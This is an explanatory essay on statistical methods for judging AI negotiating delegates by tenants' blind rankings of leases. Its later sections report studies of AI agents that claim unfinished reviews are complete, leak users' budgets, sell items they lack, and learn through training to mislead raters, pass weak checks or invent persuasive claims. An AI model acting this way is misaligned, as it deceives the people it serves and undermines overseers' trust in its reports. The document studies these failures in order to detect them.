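Suppose that in the model each extra dollar of monthly rent lowers a lease's score by 0.01, permission to keep the dog raises it by 1.5, and a 6-month term raises it by 0.6. Dividing by 0.01 converts the last two effects to dollars, so permission to keep the dog is worth $150 a month to the tenants and the shorter term $60. Lease A costs $70 a month more than B but allows the dog, so its score is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 higher, and the model predicts that 69% of tenants will prefer it. A's score is only 0.1 higher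 than C's, so the model predicts that about 52% will prefer A to C.

The evaluator can estimate these values only if the rents vary independently of the other terms. They don't in the four leases that each leave the landlord a surplus of $50 a month. Their rent is $1,900, plus $50 if the lease allows the dog and $80 if the term is 6 months, so allowing the dog always adds $50. If tenants choose a lease with the dog over the same lease without it, the evaluator learns that the dog is worth more than $50 to them, but can't separate how much they value keeping it from how much they dislike paying more. To do that, the evaluator needs to show different tenants the same terms at different rents, all of which the landlord would accept.

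The model also predicts poorly when one lease is plainly better than another. D's score is 0.3 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 43% of tenants will choose A, when hardly any would. Including many such pairs would distort the estimate of what a dollar is worth, so the evaluator should analyse them separately.

An average value can also be wrong for everyone. If half the tenants would pay $300 for the dog clause and the other half have no dog, the model may estimate the clause's value at $150. The usual solution is to let the value of a term depend on who is judging. Cattelan illustrates this with 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics, who compared six European universities in pairs and said where they would rather spend a semester. Students with good French were more likely to choose Paris. Among those who also knew English and were studying management, the Paris school's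 speciality, the model predicted that 46% would choose London, 41% would choose Paris and the rest would have no preference. For those studying another subject, it predicted 55% for London and 33% for Paris.

A tenant's age can't explain a choice by itself, because it is the same for every lease. It can matter only by changing how much the tenant values a term, for instance if older tenants care more about a long lease. The conditions of the test are easier to include in the analysis. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) lists the order of the options, time pressure and the judge's attention among the things that can affect a choice. An evaluator who records each lease's position on the page can estimate how much the position helped it and subtract that effect.

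### When people contradict themselves

People may give different answers when asked the same question twice. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in conjoint experiments, which closely resemble a comparison of deals. In these surveys, people choose between two invented options, such as political candidates or housing developments, which differ at random on several features. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published studies with new participants. They asked each person five questions, then repeated the first with the left and right options swapped.

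People gave the same answer 77% of the time on average, and between 73% and 81% in each of the eight studies. Guessing would give 50%. Inattention doesn't seem to be the main reason for the inconsistency, because the researchers had already excluded anyone who failed an attention check. When Clayton and colleagues asked people ordinary survey questions about their politics twice, a week apart, between 87% and 97% gave the same answer, compared with about 80% for conjoint questions in the same survey.

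The repeat rate can be turned into an error rate. If a tenant gives the wrong answer with probability e each time, the two answers match when both are right or both are wrong, so the repeat rate is 1 − 2e(1 − e). Solving this for e gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2(1 − repeat rate)))/2.

With a repeat rate of 80%, e is about 0.11, so each answer is wrong about 11% of the time. This is lower than the 20% contradiction rate because an error in either answer can cause a contradiction.

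These errors move the observed win rate toward 50%. If 70% of tenants truly prefer the delegate's lease, 11% of them will choose the alternative by mistake, while 11% of the other 30% will make the opposite mistake. The delegate loses more votes than it gains, so its observed win rate is about 65%. In general, with an error rate of e, the observed rate is the true rate × (1 − 2e) + e. The next table shows how errors change the observed rate when the true rate is 70%, and how many tenants the evaluator needs to detect the preference.

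| Repeat rate | Error in each answer | A true 70% appears as | Tenants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 70% | 47 |
| 90% | 5% | 68% | 59 |
| 80% | 11% | 65% | 80 |
| 75% | 15% | 64% | 96 |
| 70% | 18% | 63% | 121 |

The evaluator corrects an observed rate by reversing the formula to get (observed rate − e)/(1 − 2e). Nobody repeated the ranking in Project Deal, but if its participants had been as reliable as the average person in these surveys, e would be about 0.13 and the corrected win rate for Opus would be 65% instead of 61%. The interval would widen to 40%–86%. The correction never moves a rate across 50%, so it can't turn an inconclusive result into a significant one.

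Correcting for inconsistent answers can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose the delegate's observed win rate is 62% among younger tenants, who repeat their answers 70% of the time, and 64% among older tenants, who repeat theirs 90% of the time. The corrected rates are 69% and 66%, so the younger group prefers the delegate's deals more often. Clayton and colleagues found that reliability varies between people and is often lower among younger, male and non-white respondents. When they corrected thousands of differences between groups, about 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction. They advise measuring reliability separately in each group being compared.

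The formula assumes that only the tenant's actual preference links the two answers. None of Clayton and colleagues' 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question, but they were looking at tables of randomly combined features. A tenant with one dog clause to think about may well remember putting A above C, and would then look more reliable than they are. The evaluator can make this less likely by changing the codes and the order, and by asking other questions in between. The evaluator should also pick the repeated pair at random, because always repeating a pair containing the delegate's lease would reveal which lease is the delegate's.

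A single error rate probably doesn't cover every pair, either. Clayton and colleagues found little sign that people were less consistent when the options were more complicated or more alike, but in their surveys several features usually differed at once. With the leases, hardly anyone will choose A over D by mistake, while the choice between A and C is close to a toss-up. The correction still works with some variation in the error rate, provided that tenants who prefer the delegate's lease make mistakes as often as the others.

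Even a perfect correction removes only random error. Wu, whose participants usually didn't notice when their choices were swapped, argues that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so the wording and layout push many of them the same way. If a misleading table steers a tenant towards lease A, the tenant will choose A again, which will raise the repeat rate and make the choice look reliable.

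### Ties

An evaluator who allows ties has to decide how to count them. Suppose 40 tenants compare A with C, and 16 prefer A, 9 prefer C and 15 report a tie. Ignoring the ties gives A a win rate of 64%, but this describes only tenants with a preference. Counting each tie as half a win gives 59% and includes everyone, but doesn't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly and strongly divided.

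A model can estimate the chance of a tie directly. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) summarises the classical models that do this. Glenn and David (1960) and Rao and Kupper (1967) assume that people report a tie when the difference between two options is too small for them to notice. Davidson (1970) makes the chance of a tie proportional to the square root of the product of the two worths, so ties are most common between equally attractive options.

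Among Cattelan's students, 186 preferred London to Paris, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. When Cattelan split the undecided answers equally between the two, the model estimated that London would win 66% of the time. When she treated them as a separate answer, it estimated 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference. Both methods ranked the six universities in the same order, but she warns that the orders might differ if there were many more ties.

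Ties can occur anywhere in a full ranking, and *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's approach to cover them. Some other software instead treats a tie as a strict order that the survey was too crude to record, and adds up the probabilities of every order that would fit. That suits a tenant who was in a hurry, but if the tenant would be equally happy with either lease, the tie accurately records their preference.

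An evaluator can also treat contradictory answers to a repeated pair as a tie. Counting each tie as half a win doesn't reduce the pull towards 50%, because the expected win rate is the same as from a single answer. Leaving out the tenants who contradict themselves works better if errors are random. With an 80% repeat rate, tenants who answer the same way twice are wrong only about 1.6% of the time, so a true 70% would appear as 69%. But this probably excludes the tenants who care least about the difference between the deals.

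### Several answers from one person

If 40 tenants each rank four leases, the resulting 240 pairwise comparisons are not all independent evidence. A tenant who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Asking a tenant about each of the six pairs separately could produce 64 sets of answers, only 24 of which correspond to a ranking.

The other 40 include circular preferences, such as A over B because of the dog, B over C because of the rent, and C over A because of the shorter term. Cattelan notes that people can hold circular preferences consistently when different features decide different comparisons. An evaluator who suspects this should ask the principal to compare deals in pairs, because a ranking cannot show circular preferences and the basic Bradley-Terry model cannot represent them.

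One person's answers about different negotiations are also correlated. A principal who dislikes haggling, for example, will tend to prefer the gentler deal in each one. Suppose 20 principals each judge 10 negotiations, and the delegate wins 60% of the 200 comparisons. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. A standard adjustment divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between them. With a moderate correlation of 0.3, the 200 answers carry as much information as 54 independent ones. The margin of error would then be 13 points, and the delegate's lead over 50% would no longer be statistically significant.

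The simplest safeguard is to calculate one win rate for each person and treat those 20 figures as the data. Project Deal's analysis clustered by person, a related method, for measures such as the number of deals. Clustering still uses every answer but treats each person's answers as a block when calculating uncertainty. A more elaborate model can let each deal's worth vary by principal around an average, which also gives an estimate of how much principals disagree. With any of these methods, asking more people reduces uncertainty faster than asking the same people more questions.

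### Missing answers

Whether missing answers bias a test depends on why they are missing. In the Vienna survey, 91 students overlooked the question about Paris and Milan, which makes the estimate less precise but shouldn't favour either university. But when a tenant closes the page after seeing four disappointing leases, the missing answer would probably have been unfavourable.

Project Deal asked for the rankings before the end of its survey, so it may have captured the rankings of the nine people who didn't finish. Another eight never started, and about four of them would have had both models. With four more comparisons, Opus would have won between 17 (53%) and 21 (66%) of 32, depending on which model those people preferred.

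Any evaluator can calculate such limits. Suppose 50 tenants had started, and only the 40 who gave the delegate's lease 18 first places had finished. If none of the ten who left would have ranked it first, the rate falls from 45% to 36%, and if all of them would have, it rises to 56%. Against a benchmark of 25%, 18 or more first places out of 50 would happen by luck about one time in 18. The apparently strong evidence therefore depends on assuming that the tenants who left were much like those who stayed. Asking the ten for just their favourite would be more useful than any statistical adjustment.

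### Fixing the analysis in advance

Most of these decisions have more than one defensible answer. An evaluator could handle ties in three ways, keep or drop tenants who failed the attention check, and report first places or pairwise wins. These choices alone allow 12 analyses of the same rankings. An evaluator who tries them all and publishes the most flattering will often find a significant result for a delegate that is no better than the alternatives. This can happen to an honest evaluator, since each choice can seem reasonable once the results are visible.

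To prevent it, the evaluator can register the plan publicly, with a date, before the first tenant answers. The plan should state the rule for choosing alternatives, the benchmark, the main measure, the treatment of ties and dropouts, and which groups of principals to compare. It should also fix the number of tenants. An evaluator who checks for significance after every 20 tenants, and stops once the p-value falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive within 100 tenants, rather than 5%.

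A small pilot helps set these figures, because it gives a first estimate of the repeat rate and shows whether tenants find the task confusing. The evaluator should keep the pilot's answers out of the main result. If a tenant's comment or an odd pattern later suggests a better analysis, the evaluator can still run it, as long as they label it as unplanned and also report the registered analysis.

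## What a result says about the delegate

If a tenant ranks the delegate's lease third out of four, the ranking shows which leases the tenant prefers, but not why the delegate agreed to that one. The delegate may have misunderstood what the tenant wanted or conceded too early, which are faults that need different fixes, or it may have done nothing wrong. To find out, the evaluator needs further comparisons in which each explanation predicts a different result.

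### Explaining a low rank

| Possible explanation | Extra comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate misunderstood the tenant | Leases with different terms, all worth the same to the landlord | The tenant prefers terms the delegate didn't choose |
| The delegate bargained badly | A strong delegate negotiates the same terms with the same landlord | It gets a lower rent |
| The landlord was hard to move | The same delegates negotiate with a second landlord who has the same minimum | They all do better with the second landlord |
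| The tenant misjudged the terms | The tenant ranks the leases again after seeing what each would really cost | The delegate's lease moves up |

To test for misunderstanding, the evaluator can compare the leases that each leave the landlord a surplus of $50. If the tenant prefers the 6-month lease with the dog at $2,030, the delegate could have obtained it without bargaining harder. To find out whether the delegate misread the briefing or the briefing was incomplete, the evaluator can give the briefing to several people who have never met the tenant and ask them to rank the leases as the tenant would. If most of them also pick the 12-month lease, the briefing was incomplete. If they pick the 6-month lease, the delegate missed something in the briefing.

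A high rent can result from a weak delegate or a tough landlord, and the tenant's ranking can't show which, because every tenant prefers $1,920 to $1,950 on the same terms. To find out, the evaluator can have two delegates negotiate with two landlords who have the same minimum rent. If the tenant's delegate agrees to $1,950 with both landlords and the other delegate gets $1,920 from both, the tenant's delegate is the weaker bargainer. If both delegates agree to $1,950 with one landlord and $1,920 with the other, the first landlord is tougher. The second delegate has to be strong, because most models in Liu's benchmark gave away much of the surplus, and two weak delegates would make an ordinary landlord look tough.

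A hard landlord should make every lease in the set worse, not just the delegate's. If he seems to be the reason the delegate's lease ranked low, at least one of the alternatives was probably never available, for instance because an easier stand-in for him signed it in a re-run. The evaluator should remove any such lease and redo the ranking.

Sometimes the tenant is wrong. Someone who ranks C first because a 6-month lease sounds convenient may have forgotten the cost of moving again. A $600 move would add $100 a month over the lease. An independent person can list such costs for every lease before the tenant ranks the leases again. Another group of tenants can rank them twice without the list, to show how much rankings change anyway. If the tenant still prefers C after seeing the list, the evaluator should accept that, since the test is meant to find out what the tenant wants.

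Asking the delegate for its reasons is a poor shortcut, because AI agents often give misleading accounts of their own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes an agent that made the additions its user had requested on Spotify, abandoned the removals, marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Neither study involved negotiation, but a delegate could report that the landlord wanted a full year without asking him about six months. The evaluator can check the negotiation messages for this.

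### When the briefing leaves something out

Suppose a 6-month term is worth $120 a month to the tenant, not the $60 in the briefing. Perhaps the tenant is hoping for a job in another city and didn't think to mention it.

| Deal | Rent | Tenant's surplus if the short term is worth $60 | Tenant's surplus if it is worth $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: 6 months, dog | $2,020 | $190 | $250 |
| D: 12 months, dog | $1,920 | $230 | $230 |
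| A: 12 months, dog (the delegate's) | $1,950 | $200 | $200 |
| B: 12 months, no dog | $1,880 | $120 | $120 |

C now comes first, and the delegate's deal drops from second place to third. The best feasible lease is now 6 months with the dog, for which the tenant would pay up to $2,270 and the landlord needs $1,980, so the most the tenant can gain rises from $250 to $290 a month. The delegate's share of the best feasible surplus falls from 80% to 69%, although A is worth as much to the tenant as before.

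The delegate chose the right terms for the tenant described in the briefing. The landlord needs $80 more for the shorter term, so a tenant who values the shorter term at $60 should take 12 months, and one who values it at $120 should take 6. The drop from second to third therefore reflects an unstated preference rather than bad bargaining. D already ranked ahead of A, and whether the landlord would have accepted $30 less is a separate question.

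The evaluator can measure the preference missing from the briefing by asking the tenant at what rent C would be exactly as good as A. The briefing implies $2,010, but this tenant will say about $2,070, so the missing preference is worth about $60 to them.

People often leave things out of their instructions even when they have money at stake. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One version of the agent received the written instructions, and another received only the record of the 13 choices. The participants then made 13 new choices. The agent with the record predicted 74% of them, the agent with the instructions 71%, and an agent that knew nothing about the person 65%. As few as two past choices were enough for an agent to predict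 as well as it did with the written instructions, provided the choices were not too easy.

The instructions did worse mainly because people found their preferences hard to put into words. Ellis and Huang also had Claude write a description of each person's preferences from the record of choices. These descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human-written instructions, and an agent that used them predicted 73% of the new choices. The record's advantage over the instructions was largest for people whose choices most often broke the standard rules of rational choice under risk. Their preferences may be more complicated and so harder to describe.

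A delegate could apply this before negotiating by asking the tenant to choose between a few invented leases. If the tenant prefers 6 months at $2,050 to 12 months at $1,950, and both leases allow the dog, that one choice shows that the shorter term is worth more than $100 a month to the tenant. The delegate would need to write its own questions, because it must not see the evaluator's sealed ranking. It is unclear how much a tenant would gain, because lotteries are simpler than leases and three points is a small advantage.

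### Explaining a high rank

A delegate's lease can rank first because the other leases were poor. The evaluator can check for this by adding a lease from a stronger source, such as a professional negotiator.

The landlord might also have been unusually generous. If he needed to fill the flat by Friday, any delegate could have got the same rent, while the alternatives may have come from re-runs with a tougher stand-in for him. The tenant still has good reason to endorse the lease. But an evaluator deciding which delegate to recommend should have several of them negotiate with the same landlord, because the next landlord may not be in a hurry.

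A tenant may have favoured the delegate's lease because they recognised it, which the evaluator can test by asking tenants to guess the source of each lease. A tenant may also have overlooked an expensive term. Suppose lease A makes the tenant pay for any repair under $300, and the tenant assumed this was a standard clause. The independent list of costs, which can move a low-ranked lease up, would then move lease A down.

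Finally, the delegate may have obtained good terms by means the tenant would reject, such as inventing an offer from another landlord. After the blind ranking, the evaluator can use the messages to describe how each lease was negotiated, then ask the tenant to rank the leases again. If the delegate's lease drops, the tenant likes its terms but does not endorse how the delegate got them. This second ranking is not fully blind, because the descriptions may reveal who negotiated each lease.

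### What people think of their own delegates

Two experiments suggest that principals' answers about which delegate serves them best are a poor guide to results, although asking them would be much easier.

In the lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang let participants choose which of the two agents would decide for them. Among people for whom one agent did better than the other, 56% chose the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Participants mostly followed their expectations, with 82% picking the agent they thought would do at least as well, but those expectations were inaccurate. People who chose the agent with their written instructions believed on average that it did better, when it did worse. Those who chose the agent with the record of their choices were right on average about which was better, but greatly overestimated the difference.

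Zhu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their bargaining game. More players wanted the Advisor next time (107) than the Delegate (47) or the Coach (37), yet groups with access to the Delegate did best. Groups without AI captured about 54% of the largest possible gain, and access to the Delegate added about eight percentage points, though the evidence for that increase was weak (corrected p = 0.10).

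The same model powered all three kinds of help, but many players changed or ignored what it suggested. Players edited 29% of the Advisor's drafts, and made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 30.5% of those who used the Coach changed their offer after reading its comments.

Preferring the Advisor isn't necessarily a mistake. Many players said they valued control, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that cautious, even-handed trades can build trust between people who will deal with each other again. The players also had little chance to learn which kind of help worked best, since the instructions deliberately left out how well the AI played. The AI took more than 10 of the 60 seconds players had for each proposal, which left Advisor and Coach users less time to think and gave the Delegate a practical advantage.

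Players said which kind of help they wanted, not which trades they preferred, so the experiment can't show how they would have ranked the trades blind. Answers to a question about the delegate also depend on trust, effort and the wish to stay in control. An evaluator should report these answers separately from the blind ranking and expect the two to differ.

### Faults that a ranking doesn't show

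Tenants can't sensibly rank terms they don't understand. A clause that makes two flatmates "jointly and severally liable" looks harmless in a table, but it lets the landlord demand the whole $1,950 from either one. The independent list of costs helps only if its author notices the clause. A housing adviser could read all four leases without knowing their source and mark any clause a tenant should refuse. The evaluator could then report those marks beside the ranking.

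Rankings also miss much of what happened during the bargaining, including many of the breaches of duty that Liu found in nearly half of agreements. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, report that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation. They score such leaks separately from progress on the task. A second language model, which knows only what the conversation reveals about the user, tries to reconstruct the user's private facts from the agent's message. A judge scores how much of each fact the model recovered, from 0 to 1, and each fact is weighted from 1 to 3 by how much harm its disclosure could do.

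Suppose the tenant's private facts are the most they would pay (weight 3), the date they must leave their old flat (weight 2) and the name of their employer (weight 1). If a message gives away the maximum, hints at the date and says nothing about the employer, its leakage score is

(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.33 + 1 × 0)/6 = 0.61.

An agent can make progress on its task and still leak private information. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 58% for progress and 37% for leakage. An evaluator could score the delegate's saved messages in the same way to help explain why its deal ranked low. A high rent with a high leakage score would suggest bad bargaining, while the wrong terms with no leak would suggest a misunderstanding.

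Harm to other people can raise a deal's rank. In *BazaarBench*, a simulated second-hand market, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave five models control of 20 traders at a time for seven simulated days. Under ordinary instructions, all five tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, and a deadline made this more frequent. When the instructions told agents to exploit other traders, the share of sellers' agreed deals that went through even though the item was missing or its condition was overstated rose from 15% to 33%. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from sales of items the sellers never had.

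A seller who saw only the two weekly totals would probably rank the dishonest week first. Wang and colleagues used invented users, so we don't know how many real sellers would change their minds after learning where the extra $13 came from. To catch this kind of harm, an evaluator has to check the delegate's promises against what the seller actually owned.

### How a delegate could learn to win the comparison

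A delegate's developer could train it on principals' rankings, rewarding it for deals that come first. That would teach it much about what tenants like, but also which terms they overlook. Suppose most tenants look at the rent and the dog clause and skim the rest. The landlord might accept $1,910 instead of $1,950 in return for a fee of two months' rent if the tenant leaves early. The lower rent saves the tenant $480 over a full year. If one tenant in four leaves early, the $3,820 fee costs tenants $955 on average. The new lease would win more comparisons than A while leaving the average tenant about $475 worse off.

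Hiding the source doesn't prevent this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and did not know whether the model had written it before or after this training. They approved the work of the trained models 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was barely more likely to be correct. In one test, they accepted 65% of wrong answers about the text, up from 41%.

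The programming test most resembles the lease with the exit fee. The evaluators usually checked a program with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' tests. The models were small and are now old, but the incentive to satisfy a quick check doesn't depend on a model's size.

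A later experiment measured the harm to the user. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping adviser. For one, a language model playing the customer rated the advice straight after the conversation. For the other, the model saw a simulated outcome before rating the advice, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed. They then tested both advisers on 200 people.

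| What people reported or got | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product met their need (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator who asked only right after the conversation would have rated the two advisers about equally. The first had learned to exaggerate, for instance by claiming that products met requirements they didn't. Tenants in a blind comparison see a table of terms, not a sales pitch, so a delegate can't claim that a lease allows dogs when it doesn't. But it can still favor terms whose drawbacks appear only later.

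Liang and colleagues' remedy could work for leases too. Before the tenant ranks the leases, the evaluator would describe what each one would mean in a few ordinary situations, such as a broken boiler or a move in month eight. The tenant would then read "leaving in month eight costs $3,820" beside the $1,910 lease. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even when they are partly wrong, as long as the AI's own output can't influence them. The delegate should therefore not influence which situations the evaluator describes.

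Training would be riskier still if it rewarded the delegate for rankings made after tenants read its report. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, arguing from a fixed list of evidence. The reward depended almost entirely on how far they moved a juror, played by another model, towards conviction. When the juror began sceptical, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest arguments often persuaded the juror too, but the reward did not favour them over invented claims.

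The trained prosecutors also became worse at recognising claims they had made up, so asking a delegate whether its report is accurate would be a weak check. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for misleading ones. For a delegate, the penalties could be based on comparing its report with the negotiation messages.

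Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a system can also come to exploit an evaluator's mistakes without training, when developers select among its outputs or revise its instructions. Selection can raise a score even if the evaluator makes no systematic mistakes. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a delegate on 40 tenants each, and all ten have a true win rate of 50%. On average, the highest-scoring version will win about 62% of its comparisons. The chance that at least one version will be statistically significantly ahead is 18%, rising to 41% with 27 versions.

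*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that works like a blind comparison, with visitors choosing between answers from two anonymous models. It allowed a few companies to test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

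Companies whose models appeared more often also collected more of the visitors' questions and votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training set from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set also drawn from the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the gain may come from better matching what people want, but the researchers consider it a sign that models were adapting to the Arena itself. A delegate's operator who keeps the rankings from earlier tests would have the same advantage over a newcomer.

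Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on the number of private versions and permanent publication of every score. An evaluator of delegates could adopt both rules, and use new tenants and new alternatives for each test. It would also help to track something the developer doesn't train on, such as tenants' rankings after several months or the housing adviser's marks. If the win rate keeps rising while these don't improve, the delegate is probably learning to win the comparison rather than to negotiate better leases.
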